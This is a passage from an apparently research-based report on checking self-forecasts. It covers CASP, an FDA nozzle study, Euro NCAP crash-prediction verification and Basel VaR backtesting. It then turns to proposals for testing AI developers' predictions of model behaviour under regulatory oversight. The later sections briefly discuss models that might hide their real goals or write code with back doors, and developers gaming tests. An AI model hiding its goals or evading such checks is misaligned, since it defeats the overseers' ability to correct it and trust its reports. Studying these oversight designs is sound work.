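Each target can serve in a blind test only once, and CASP has used about 1,300 in 16 rounds. The organisers say good targets are harder to find now that they concentrate on problems deep learning has not solved. They also cannot be sure how many they will get. The organisers of CAPRI, a partner contest for complexes, note that laboratories submit targets piecemeal throughout the season.

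A category with few targets gives only a rough idea of how good a method is. If a method succeeds on five of eight antibody complexes, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 25% to 91%.

The organisers' search for hard targets causes a different problem. They tell laboratories that a protein is probably too easy for CASP if AlphaFold3 can produce a good structure for it, which is a sensible way to find unsolved problems but unfair to AlphaFold3. Suppose AlphaFold3 and a rival each fail on 30% of proteins, independently. On the proteins AlphaFold3 got wrong, the rival would succeed 70% of the time and AlphaFold3 never, even though they are equally good. The real bias is probably smaller, because most rivals build on AlphaFold and share many of its failures. Choosing targets this way also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare, because a fall in the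 average may only mean that the targets were harder.

### The FDA's nozzle study

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including pumps and tubes that carry blood. Fast or swirling flow can damage blood cells, and manufacturers often simulate the flow to show that a device is safe. The FDA organised a study to find out how far to trust such simulations, and Stewart and colleagues published it in 2012. The study used a simple nozzle that narrows gradually to a thin throat and then widens abruptly, producing several kinds of flow that may harm blood.

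*FDA's Nozzle Numerical Simulation Challenge* reports that 28 groups from around the world simulated flow through the nozzle at five rates, ranging from smooth to turbulent flow. Meanwhile, three laboratories measured the flow in physical copies of the nozzle by tracking particles carried in the fluid. The groups knew the nozzle's shape and the flow rates, but they had no published results to match because the measurements were still under way. Using three laboratories helped the FDA distinguish errors in the simulations from errors in the measurements.

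The simulations differed considerably from one another and from the measurements. According to *Fluid–Structure Interaction Analyses of Biological Systems Using Smoothed-Particle Hydrodynamics*, the predicted speeds along the centre of the nozzle were accurate in the entrance and the narrowing section, but widely scattered in the throat and beyond the abrupt widening. A manufacturer would most need accurate predictions in those last two regions, where the flow was fastest or most disturbed.

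The groups had also rated their own expertise, but these ratings did not correspond to their accuracy. Some self-described experts were far off, and some self-described beginners did well. A regulator should therefore be wary of accepting a simulation just because an experienced engineer made it.

The FDA put the measurements and the submitted simulations online, which was useful to other engineers but meant that nobody could use the nozzle for a blind test again. The agency also sponsored a study of a blood pump. In *Optimization of a centrifugal blood pump designed using an industrial method*, a later team used that pump to check its own method. Its simulation gave a top speed of 7.18 metres per second, 17% below the measured 8.7. The stated measurement uncertainty was only 0.5, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the gap.

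### How accurate a simulation has to be

Neither study settled how closely a simulation must match the measurements before a regulator accepts it. In *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* (2017), Hariharan, D'Souza and colleagues, most of them at the FDA, proposed that the answer should depend on how near the results are to a safety limit. This method works only where there is a clear limit. Suppose the stress on the blood must stay below 150 pascals. A simulation that gives 60 when the true figure is 75 is 20% too low, but the device is safe. One that gives 140 when the true figure is 154 is only 9% too low, but it would make an unsafe device appear safe.

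In its 2021 draft guidance, the FDA complained that manufacturers often gave no clear reason to believe their simulations (Lenz, 2022). The agency published the final version, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, in November 2023. In it, the FDA asks for a level of evidence that depends on the risk of relying on the model.

The guidance distinguishes calibration from validation. In calibration, a manufacturer adjusts a model until it fits a set of measurements. In validation, the manufacturer compares the model with measurements not used in calibration.

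This distinction is about which data the manufacturer used, not what its engineers had seen. If they measured ten heart valves, fitted their model to five and tested it on the other five, they could still have chosen a kind of model they knew would suit the second five. To rule this out, someone else would have to withhold the measurements of the second five until the engineers had submitted their predictions.

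The FDA's guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes that the guidance does not apply to standalone AI models.

### What carries over to AI models

Much of CASP's design would suit forecasts of how AI models will do on a test. An outside laboratory could write the questions and keep them secret, several developers could submit forecasts identified only by number, and assessors with no forecast of their own could score them. Nobody would need access to the models' inner workings. CASP also asks predictors to estimate the accuracy of each part of their structures, and according to CASP these estimates are consistently reliable. AI developers could likewise state how large an error they expect in each forecast.

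This design is harder to apply to forecasts of misbehaviour in public use. The laboratories that supply CASP's experimental structures are usually separate from the teams predicting them, but OpenAI both forecasts how ChatGPT will behave and holds the conversation records needed to check its forecasts.

A protein also keeps the same shape whatever anyone predicts, but a company can change a released model's instructions or safety filters, and the model's users can start asking for different things. Even a good forecast may therefore turn out wrong. Assessors would need to record which version of the model they measured, and when.

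CASP can also compare methods on dozens of largely unrelated targets in one summer. A developer releases only a few major models a year, and its forecasts for a single model can all be wrong for the same reason. A faulty simulator, for example, distorted several of OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4. Assessors would probably need several releases to learn as much about a developer's forecasting as one CASP round reveals about a method.

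## Car makers and banks that forecast their own results

Car makers and banks know their own products best and gain from good results, but safety raters and banking supervisors still use their forecasts. These forecasts can't be blinded the way protein structure predictions can, because nobody can hide a car from its maker or a trading portfolio from the bank that owns it. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, asks makers to predict their test results, then has an outside laboratory check a subset of the predictions, called the verification sample. Banking supervisors let large banks forecast their own trading losses, and raise a bank's capital requirement if losses exceed the forecast too often.

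Euro NCAP is a consumer rating body, not a regulator. *Euro NCAP* (2026), by the European road-safety organisation ETSC, calls the Euro NCAP scheme a "voluntary safety rating". Euro NCAP's secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, told WardsAuto that its American counterpart, NHTSA, was "hamstrung by being a government regulatory body". A poor Euro NCAP rating may reduce a maker's sales, but it does not take the car off the market.

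### Predicting head injuries point by point

To find out how badly a car would injure a pedestrian or cyclist, a laboratory fires an artificial head at the bonnet, windscreen and surrounding parts at 40 km/h. It measures the deceleration and calculates the Head Injury Criterion, or HIC15:

HIC15 = maximum of (t2 - t1) × (average deceleration between t1 and t2)^2.5

Deceleration is in multiples of gravity, time is in seconds, and the interval from t1 to t2 can last at most 15 milliseconds. A steady deceleration of 100 times gravity for 10 milliseconds gives 0.01 × 100^2.5, or 1,000. The exponent gives a short, violent stop a much higher score than a long, gentle one.

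The result depends on what lies under the surface, so a car can be safe at one point and dangerous a few inches away. The laboratory therefore marks a grid on the front of the car. The worked example in Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impact* (2026) has 259 grid points, far more than is practical to test. Before the laboratory marks or tests the car, the maker has to predict the result at every point, either as an HIC15 value or as a colour.

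| Predicted colour | HIC15 | Points | Measured HIC15 that confirms the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 650 | 1.00 | Below 722 |
| Yellow | 650 to 1,000 | 0.75 | 591 to 1,111 |
| Orange | 1,000 to 1,350 | 0.50 | 909 to 1,500 |
| Brown | 1,350 to 1,700 | 0.25 | 1,227 to 1,889 |
| Red | 1,700 or more | 0 | 1,545 or more |

The ranges in the last column allow for differences of about 10% between laboratories. If a point's measurement falls outside its range, the point gets the colour that matches the measurement.

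Euro NCAP's Secretariat chooses the test points at random, in proportion to the predicted colours. The sponsor of the car's assessment pays for ten tests, and the maker can pay for up to ten more. The maker must say how many extra tests it wants when it submits its predictions, and the Secretariat draws all the points at once. The maker therefore can't order more tests to improve its average after a bad start.

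The laboratory then divides the total points the sampled locations earned by the total the maker predicted for them. It multiplies the predicted score for the rest of the grid by this correction factor.

Suppose a car has only 12 grid points and the maker predicts a total score of 9.0. The laboratory tests ten of the grid points. The maker predicted that these ten would earn 7.5 points, but they earn 6.75. The correction factor is therefore 6.75/7.5, or 0.90, which reduces the predicted total from 9.0 to 8.1. That is 67.5% of the 12-point maximum. Head protection is worth ten points in the rating, so the car gets 6.75 points instead of the predicted 7.5.

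The correction can also raise a score. In Euro NCAP's example, ten locations earned 7.00 points against the maker's prediction of 6.25, giving a correction factor of 1.12. Three locations beat their predictions by at least one full colour. A fourth, predicted yellow, measured 600, which would normally be green, but it stayed yellow because the result was within the tolerance. ANCAP's *Assessment Protocol Vulnerable Road User Protection* (2023), from the equivalent body for Australia and New Zealand, gives an example of a downward correction. Ten locations predicted to earn 7.00 points earned 6.50, so the grid's predicted score of 144 points fell to about 134.

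Under its 2023 rules, Euro NCAP accepted predictions only if the correction factor was between 0.850 and 1.150, and it kept the same range in its July 2026 rules. Older rules allowed factors from 0.750 to 1.250. If a factor is outside the range, Euro NCAP investigates the cause, and the Secretariat decides what to do rather than applying a fixed penalty.

### What the correction factor can and cannot catch

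Statisticians call this a ratio estimate. It uses the maker's knowledge of which parts of the car are better than others, but takes the overall level from the laboratory. Because the factor corrects the overall level, on average a maker gains nothing by exaggerating evenly across the car and loses nothing by being too cautious, unless that caution pushes the factor outside the permitted range.

With only ten tests, however, the result depends partly on luck. Suppose the average predicted score is 0.75 per point, and a fifth of the predictions are one colour too optimistic. The correct factor would be 0.933. If errors turn up at random, there is an 11% chance that ten tests will find none of them and the maker will keep its inflated score. The chance of finding at least five, which would push the factor below 0.850 and start an investigation, is 3%. With 20 tests, the chance of finding no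 errors falls to about 1%. A maker that knew it had exaggerated would therefore have a reason to stay with ten tests, though an honest one might pay for more to avoid an unlucky draw.

A more systematic weakness is that the tolerance lets a maker gain by rounding every borderline result in its own favour. If a maker's own tests give a point a HIC15 of 700, the honest prediction is yellow, worth 0.75. But if the maker predicts green and the laboratory also measures 700, the prediction is within the tolerance and the point earns 1.00. The correction factor will not reveal this, although the gain is limited to points near a boundary and the maker risks losing it if the laboratory's measurement is higher than its own.

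A maker can colour parts of the car blue if they behave too erratically to predict. To stop makers from using blue to avoid awkward predictions, Euro NCAP limits it to a few structures, such as wiper arms and headlamp glass, and to eight zones of one or two adjacent points each. The maker must justify each blue point with test results or simulations. The laboratory tests one point in every zone and applies the result to the whole zone. These tests do not affect the correction factor. An AI developer might find a similar category useful for behaviours it cannot forecast, provided somebody measured all of them.

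Other points are so predictable that testing them at random would mostly waste money. A green point in the middle of the windscreen is exempt from the ordinary draw if green points surround it, it is more than 165 millimetres from the frame and there is nothing behind the glass. At least one test must still be on an exempt point, so a maker cannot be certain that any particular one will go unchecked.

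The rules also limit several other ways the maker could influence the result. Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impacts Protocol* (2025), the laboratory compares its grid with the maker's at three places. If they differ by more than 10 millimetres, the two sides look for the cause before continuing, because a prediction for one spot is a poor guide to the result at another. The maker's staff may watch the preparations and ask for changes, but only laboratory staff may make them. Anyone who interferes gets a warning the first time and must leave the site the second time. Euro NCAP's *OEM Pre-test Data* (2026) lists what the maker must submit beforehand, including the grid's coordinates and the reasons for any blue points.

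These predictions are blinded only in a limited sense. A maker can run the same test on its own cars as often as it likes, so it may already have measured every point. But it submits its predictions before the Secretariat draws the points and the laboratory tests them.

If a maker declines to predict, the laboratory uses a testing procedure from 2011, extended to cover more of the car. Makers don't predict leg injuries. The laboratory tests every second point along the front, and each untested point gets the worse result of its neighbours, so missing information counts against the maker. In one of Euro NCAP's examples, a car with nine points earned 0.74 in the middle, 0 two places out and 1.00 at the edge. The untested points on either side of the zero also got 0, and the car scored 30% of the maximum. A maker that thinks this unfair can pay for more tests, but it has to name the points before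 the Secretariat chooses where testing begins.

### Predicting automatic braking

Euro NCAP uses a different penalty for systems that brake automatically or warn the driver before a collision. For each scenario, such as a child running out from behind parked cars, the maker predicts its car's performance by colouring the cells of a table. Each cell is a combination of conditions, such as the car's speed and the part of the car that would hit the child. The colour mostly depends on how fast the car is still going when it hits the target, and green means no collision.

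According to Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), the organisation randomly selects three to five cells from the standard range of each scenario and two from an extended range with less common speeds and positions. The total across all scenarios is 87 standard and 54 extended tests. Euro NCAP never selects cells that the maker predicted would be red, because red cells earn no points and the maker gains nothing by predicting a worse result than the car would achieve.

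If a car does more than 2 km/h worse than predicted, the maker can pay for two more runs, and the car passes if it succeeds in both. This protects a good system from a single unlucky run but also helps a mediocre one. A car that achieves the predicted result 90% of the time would pass 98% of the time under this rule, and one that achieves it only half the time would pass 62.5% of the time.

The laboratory also changes the conditions slightly, for example by making the target move a little faster or having a human steer instead of a robot. For each scenario, it picks one variation at random from those the maker claimed the car could handle. If the car fails, it loses credit for that variation in that scenario. If it fails the same variation in two scenarios with the same kind of target, such as pedestrians, it loses credit for it in all scenarios with that kind of target, including those where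 the laboratory didn't test that variation.

Euro NCAP tests some claims rarely or never. For performance in rain, fog or low sun, it relies on data the maker collected on real roads. These conditions are hard to reproduce on a test track, but they may be the ones in which a sensor is most likely to fail.

The penalty for a wrong prediction depends on the evidence behind it. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2025), the first version of these rules, distinguishes virtual testing from a self-claim. In virtual testing, the car maker supports its predictions with simulations that meet set standards. In a self-claim, it gives only the predicted colours. The table shows how much of its score a car kept in a scenario with five standard tests.

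| Tests passed | Virtual testing | Self-claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a maker predicts green for every cell, but the car would pass in only 80% of them and hit the target hard enough for red in the rest. Leaving retests aside, the maker would keep 80% of the score on average with virtual testing and about 66% with a self-claim. If it had correctly predicted red for the bad cells, it would have scored 80% with either method. Exaggeration therefore gains nothing on average with virtual testing and lowers the score with a self-claim. If the simulations failed to meet the standards, Euro NCAP treated the predictions for the whole group of related scenarios as self-claims, so a maker could not get the milder penalty by submitting a poor simulation.

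Unlike the correction factor for head injuries, this table did not reward makers for doing better than predicted. A maker unsure whether a cell would be green or yellow had to weigh the points it would lose by predicting yellow against the risk of failing a test.

### Value at risk and the Basel backtest

Banks hold capital, which is money from shareholders and retained profits, to absorb losses. Since the 1990s, supervisors have let large banks use their own models to work out how much capital they need for trading losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the standards for this, which take effect when countries adopt them.

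The central forecast in this system is value at risk, or VaR. A bank that states a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million is forecasting a 1% chance that its trading positions will lose more than $10 million the next day. VaR does not measure how far a loss might exceed that amount, so a loss of $11 million and a loss of $500 million would both count only as exceeding the forecast.

A low VaR saves the bank money. Under the Basel Committee's 1996 rules, a bank's capital requirement was at least three times the recent average of its ten-day VaR. A common way to approximate a ten-day VaR is to multiply the one-day VaR by the square root of ten. With this method, a bank with a one-day VaR of $10 million got a ten-day VaR of $31.6 million and needed about $95 million of capital.

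The Committee required a backtest to discourage banks from understating VaR. The bank compares each day's forecast with that day's trading result over the last 250 trading days, about a year. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR counts as an exception. A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. The number of exceptions puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines the multiplier.

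| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Increase in capital | Chance with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | None | 89.2% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 13% | 6.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 17% | 2.7% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 22% | 1.0% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 28% | 0.08% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 33% | 0.03% |

The last column assumes that exceptions on different days are independent. The chance of exactly k exceptions is then

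C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250-k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For zero to four exceptions, this gives 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. A bank with a perfectly correct model therefore has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions, and so of leaving the green zone through bad luck.

The Committee could have reduced this risk by starting the yellow zone at a higher number of exceptions, but it would then have missed more bad models. Even with the zone starting at five, a model that produces exceptions on 2% of days, twice the stated rate, has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. One that produces them on 3% of days still has a 13% chance. This is why a bank in the yellow zone can try to persuade its supervisor that the model is sound, for example by arguing that markets moved in an exceptional way. In the red zone, the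 supervisor normally presumes that the model is faulty and may stop the bank from using it.

The supervisor has less control here than Euro NCAP has over its tests. It sets the rules and can examine the records, but the bank makes the forecast, calculates the trading result and counts the exceptions. The bank has little room to alter the result for shares or government bonds, because anyone can look up their prices. For rarely traded assets, however, the bank may have to estimate the price itself, and a generous estimate can hide an exception.

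In 2019 the Committee finalised new standards that base capital on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. They keep the backtest of the 99% VaR and the same zones. The multiplier now runs from 1.5 to 2, so the percentage penalties are about the same as before. The standards also require backtests of individual trading desks, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level can no longer use the bank's model to set its capital. Countries have adopted these standards at different speeds.

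### Banks that overstated their risk

The first detailed studies found that banks forecast too much risk, even though a low VaR saves capital. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002), in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, examined the daily forecasts and trading results of six large American banks from 1998 to early 2000. The banks' forecasts were generally too high, but losses sometimes exceeded them by a wide margin and on days close together, particularly during the market turmoil of autumn 1998. A simple statistical model that used only each bank's past trading results did about as well as the bank's own complicated one, with lower VaRs on average.

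Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) found a much stronger effect in *Do Banks Overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, which covers six large Canadian banks. Over 7,354 trading days, correct 99% forecasts should have produced about 74 exceptions, but there were two. The researchers estimated that individual banks had overstated their VaR by 19% to 79%.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Two exceptions in 7,354 days is a rate of 0.027%. If trading results followed a normal distribution, losses would exceed 2.33 standard deviations on 1% of days and 3.46 on 0.027% of days, so the banks' forecasts would have been about 49% too high. Large losses are more common in real markets than in a normal distribution, so the true figure could well be higher.

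The capital penalties alone cannot explain the banks' caution. The next table shows what a bank could expect if it multiplied a correct VaR by a constant, again assuming a normal distribution and the 1996 multipliers.

| Stated VaR as a share of the correct one | Average exceptions a year | Average multiplier | Average capital compared with honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.8 | 3.67 | 4% lower |
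| 90% | 4.5 | 3.26 | 4% lower |
| 100% | 2.5 | 3.05 | – |
| 110% | 1.3 | 3.00 | 8% higher |
| 120% | 0.7 | 3.00 | 18% higher |

A bank that reports its risk honestly expects the penalties to raise its required capital by less than 2%, while overstating its value at risk (VaR) by 20% to avoid them would raise it by 18%. If capital were all that mattered, the bank would do slightly better by understating its risk than by reporting it honestly.

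Banks may have been cautious because exceptions have other consequences. A bank that understated its VaR by 20% would have about a one in four chance of reaching the red zone in a given year and might lose permission to use its model. Supervisors and shareholders may ask awkward questions after even a few exceptions, but rarely after a year without any. The managers who would have to answer these questions may care more about avoiding them than about the cost of extra capital.

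There are also more innocent explanations. Pérignon and his co-authors point to extreme caution and to the way banks combine risks. If a bank has a VaR of $6 million for shares and $8 million for currencies, and the two are unrelated, the combined VaR is about $10 million under a normal distribution. A bank that adds them gets $14 million, which is 40% too high. Berkowitz and O'Brien note that the trading results in their data included fees and other steady income. This income offsets some losses and makes exceptions rarer, even if the VaR is correct for the positions themselves.

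In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk During and Before the Financial Crisis*, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2014) found that large American banks' forecasts were again very conservative before the crisis, but that during it losses exceeded the forecasts too often and in clusters. The models were slow to adjust, so their wide margin in calm markets gave little protection when conditions changed. A backtest that covered only the calm years would have missed this problem.

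Banks also seem to understate risk more when their capital is scarce. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that a bank's losses exceeded its stated risk substantially more often in the quarter after its own capital fell. This is hard to explain by the way banks add up risks, since that should not change when capital falls. The Basel penalties rise in steps with the number of times losses exceed stated risk, so banks have more to gain from understating risk at some counts than at others. The paper used these differences to find further signs that banks were responding to the incentive.

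Together, these studies suggest that banks' forecasts responded to the consequences of being wrong, sometimes but not always by becoming more cautious, and that the formal penalty was probably not the most important consequence. The Canadian result is strong evidence that the forecasts were too high, but it does little to show why.

The design of the backtest also let banks keep overstating their risk. Too many exceptions raise the multiplier used to set a bank's capital requirement, but too few don't change it. A correct model has an 8.1% chance of producing no exceptions in a year and less than a 1% chance of producing none in two, so a supervisor could easily have noticed that something was wrong. Euro NCAP's correction factor for head injuries, by contrast, adjusts forecasts in both directions, so a car maker that forecasts too cautiously gets its points back. A supervisor might reasonably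 prefer banks to hold too much capital, but an inflated VaR is less informative. If one bank overstates its risk by 19% and another by 79%, a supervisor can't tell from their stated figures which is taking more risk. A test of AI developers' predictions that penalises only underestimates of harm would probably have the same problem.

### Independent validation inside the bank

A backtest shows whether a forecast was wrong but not why, and collecting enough data may take a year. Supervisors therefore also expect banks to have someone other than the developers examine a model before using it and periodically afterwards.

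The best-known American text on this is the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in April 2011. It covered all kinds of models, including lending and pricing models as well as VaR. Under the guidance, the people validating a model should generally not be responsible for developing or using it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. The agencies may have revised or replaced the guidance since 2011.

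The 2011 guidance let a bank's own staff validate its models instead of requiring an outside firm. Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent person reviewed it critically. The agencies cared more about "effective challenge", their term for criticism from people who can find a model's faults and get them corrected. They argued that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on a quick approval, and lacks influence if the head of trading can ignore their objections.

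Under the guidance, validators should examine whether the model's theory and assumptions make sense, monitor whether it still works as markets and products change, and compare its forecasts with actual outcomes. For this comparison, they should use data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The developers may still have seen that data, as under the FDA's guidance for medical devices.

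Validators can catch errors that a backtest would miss. If a bank added its VaRs for shares and currencies as though they always rose and fell together, it would have few exceptions and stay safely in the backtest's green zone, but a validator who read the calculation would find the mistake. However, a validator employed by the bank may hesitate to delay a profitable product. Supervisors can ask to see the validator's objections and the bank's answers, but the public usually sees neither.

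## Proposals and rules for testing AI developers' predictions

No regulator seems to test AI developers' predictions the way Euro NCAP tests car makers'. Researchers have proposed ways to do it. The European Union asks developers for one kind of forecast, but does not require anyone to check whether it came true.

### Chan's prediction evaluations

Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations, which test what it can do or tends to do. But the public will use the model in far more situations than any developer can test. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), Chan suggests measuring how well a developer understands its model by asking the developer to predict the results of tests it has not run. He calls this a prediction evaluation. If the developer can't predict those results, he argues, it probably can't predict how the model will behave in public use either.

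Chan's main example is an imaginary licensing system in which a developer needs a regulator's approval to release a high-risk model. The developer submits the model and its own test results, and the process then has six steps:

1. The regulator builds new tests, which cover the same kinds of task but can use more varied inputs.
2. It puts the developer in a monitored environment where the developer cannot run the new tests on the model.
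3. It gives the developer a detailed description of the tests.
4. For each test, it asks whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
5. The developer submits its predictions.
6. The regulator compares them with what the model actually does.

For example, if the developer had tested whether the model could help make certain chemical weapons, the new tests could cover others. Testers could also give the model a tool, such as web search, that it lacked in the developer's tests.

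A developer that needs a licence has a strong incentive to cheat by running the new tests and presenting the results as predictions. Chan lists several further limits a regulator could try. It could describe the tests only in outline, describe only some of them, or give the developer fewer initial results to work from. It could also restrict the developer's time, computing power or access to the model. He warns against limits so strict that nobody could predict the test results of even a well-understood model.

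None of these limits can remove what the developer's staff already know. A large company may have run thousands of tests during development, and some may closely resemble the regulator's. Correct predictions would then reflect knowledge of earlier results rather than an understanding of how the model behaves in new situations. To prevent this, the regulator would have to make its tests different enough from the company's, which is hard without knowing every test the company has run.

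Chan would let either side run the tests in the last step, but notes that a developer might alter the results to match its predictions. A regulator that can afford to run the tests itself should therefore do so. It could save money by running only a random sample, as Euro NCAP does.

If the predictions are poor, the regulator could ask for more extensive testing or closer monitoring after release. It could also block the release, or even further training, until the developer predicts better. Chan would make the response depend on how much harm the model could cause.

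### How many correct answers show skill

Chan treats accuracy close to 50% on yes-or-no questions as little better than chance. Suppose a regulator sets 100 tests, and a developer with no idea how its model will do flips a coin to predict each result. The table shows how often the developer would get at least a given number right.

| Correct answers | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
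|---|---|
| 55 | 18% |
| 59 | 4.4% |
| 63 | 0.6% |
| 65 | 0.2% |

By the usual 5% standard, a developer needs 59 correct answers out of 100 to show that it is not just guessing. A developer that can predict 70% of results would reach 59 about 99% of the time, but one that can predict 60% would reach it only about 62% of the time. A hundred tests are therefore enough to detect substantial skill, but would often miss slight skill.

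This assumes that the tests are independent. If they were ten versions of each of ten tasks, and the model passed either all or none of the versions of each task, the regulator would in effect have only ten tests. A developer that flipped one coin per task would get at least 60 answers right 38% of the time.

Beating a coin flip is also too easy a standard when most tests have the same result. If the model passes 85 of the 100 tests, a developer that predicts a pass every time gets 85 right without knowing anything about individual tests.

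Now suppose a better-informed developer predicts that the model will fail 15 particular tests. The model fails nine of those and six others. The developer gets 88 answers right, three more than "always yes". Their answers differ on only 15 tests, where the developer is right on nine and "always yes" on six. Coin flips would get at least nine of 15 right about 30% of the time, so the regulator could not conclude that the developer was more accurate.

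But the developer clearly knew something about which tests would fail. Someone who named 15 tests at random would find about two of the failures on average, and nine or more less than once in 100,000 attempts. Counting correct answers misses this knowledge because a developer who can only answer yes or no can't say that a test is more likely than usual to fail.

Asking for probabilities would reveal it. If the developer had given each of the 15 tests a 60% chance of failure and each of the rest 7%, its Brier score would have been 0.092, better than the 0.128 from giving every test a 15% chance.

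Chan suggests that a control group of independent people also predict the results, knowing only basic facts such as the model's size and training compute. This would help because the group would probably guess that a large model passes most tests, and the developer would have to do better than that. However, the group might be easy to beat because it would not know how the previous model had done. A control group that could see the previous model's results on the same tests would set a more useful standard, since a forecast that nothing would change did about as well as OpenAI's own forecast for GPT-5.4.

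### Is it worth doing?

Chan is unsure. He points out that a developer with doubts about its test results could run a wider range of tests. If the model behaved safely in all of them, the developer might be justified in releasing it even if some results were surprising.

However, the regulator in Chan's scheme has to run new tests anyway, and asking for predictions first adds fairly little to the cost. The predictions can also show how well a company anticipates its model's failures, which the test results alone do not. Suppose two companies' models each fail five of 100 safety tests, but one company predicted four of its model's failures and the other predicted none. The first company is better placed to guard against similar failures that nobody tested for.

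Chan also worries that prediction skill may not vary enough to be worth measuring for each developer. If every developer got between 62 and 66 answers right out of 100, the differences could easily be due to chance, and the regulator would learn almost nothing about any particular developer. Chan replies that it would still be useful to know that people in general predict badly. A regulator could respond by requiring wider testing from everyone. He also suggests that developers try the exercise internally first, varying the time, information and compute they allow. This would show whether scores differ much before any licence depends on them.

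Penalties are harder to design, because penalising underestimates more than overestimates would lead developers to predict many successes that they do not expect. A regulator might want to do this, since a developer that underestimates a dangerous capability may release a model that does serious harm. Suppose the regulator deducts five points when a model succeeds at a dangerous task that the developer said it would fail, and one point for the opposite mistake. A developer that thinks the chance of success is p expects to lose 5p points by answering "no" and 1 - p points by answering "yes". It should therefore answer "yes" whenever p is above one sixth, even if it thinks the model will probably fail. Large banks overstated their trading risks under similarly one-sided rules, though probably mainly for other reasons.

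Chan offers two remedies. The regulator could assess the reasoning behind each prediction as well as its accuracy, which would require expert staff and leave more to their judgement. Or it could look for developers that consistently overestimate across several exercises and penalise them, which is simpler but takes longer.

A regulator could instead ask for probabilities, score them with a proper scoring rule and apply caution only when deciding how to respond. For example, it could require extra safeguards whenever the stated chance of a dangerous success exceeded one sixth. Developers would still have some incentive to mislead, since one that wanted to avoid the safeguards could state 15% whatever it believed. To deter this, the penalty for a bad score would have to cost the developer more than the safeguards.

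### Stricter proposals

In a 2023 post on his website, turntrout, the AI researcher Alex Turner proposed a much harder test. A government would give the developer a range of prompts, and the developer would have to predict, without running the model, the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. For the prompt "In the year 2042, humans finally", a developer might predict that the most likely next token is "unlocked", at 4%. The developer would pass if its average error, measured in logarithms of the probabilities, was below a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.69 in natural logarithms, for instance, the predictions could be off by a factor of about two on average.

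Turner would let developers use other AI models for help only if the developers could predict those models' outputs equally well. This would stop a developer from running an older, similar model and copying its probabilities. He also suggested testing at regular points during training, so that a developer could not unknowingly finish training a dangerous model.

Turner expected nobody would be able to train new frontier models for a long time under this rule, and welcomed that. He hoped companies would respond by researching how their models work and building more predictable ones. But he admitted the test might be too strict, since predicting even a tiny language model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters (adjustable numbers) would probably take serious effort. One way to relax it would be to start with a generous error limit and tighten it over time.

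Passing the test would not necessarily mean that a model is safe. Turner thought it possible, though fairly unlikely, that a company would understand important parts of a model and still not realise that it becomes dangerous when it generates longer text. He first presented passing the test as sufficient for release, but withdrew that claim in June 2023. He said that governments should probably ban powerful models indefinitely and consider this kind of test as an additional tool.

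He has since disowned the proposal altogether, because he changed his mind about the danger rather than because he found a flaw in the test. He no longer believes that ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, will produce a model that hides its real goals, so he no longer considers pretraining very large models inherently dangerous.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulation require developers to publish the assumptions behind their safety evaluations and justify them to outside experts. This also puts the burden of proof on developers, but it does not include a prediction test.

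The paper's list includes seven assumptions about future models. According to the paper, developers typically look for precursor capabilities, which are simpler abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. For instance, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. If a model shows a precursor, the developer stops until it has adequate precautions.

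This works only if the precursor appears early enough for a test to detect it before the dangerous ability emerges. If a developer tests its model each time the training compute doubles, and the dangerous ability takes only 50% more compute than the precursor, both could first show up in the same test. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can yet predict how large this gap will be, or whether there will be one.

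The last of the seven assumptions is that the developer can forecast capabilities accurately from its evaluations. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a good track record could give some confidence, but wrote in 2024 that no such records existed. They also doubt there will be time to build them, because dangerous models may be only a few generations away. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 are a small start, but they concern how often one model misbehaved, not when a dangerous capability will appear.

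They propose that work on a high-risk system should stop unless its developer can show that the assumptions hold with very high probability. Since they argue that several of these assumptions can't currently be justified, the rule would probably halt such work at once. Chan's approach is more flexible. Each exercise yields many predictions, so it could also produce some of the missing track record. But those predictions concern a model that already exists, so good scores would not show that the developer could make accurate predictions about the next one.

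### What the EU Code asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to an official forecasting duty. Companies sign it voluntarily and can then use it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must write a framework for managing "systemic" risks, such as models helping with cyberattacks, and generally divide each risk into tiers based mainly on what a model can do.

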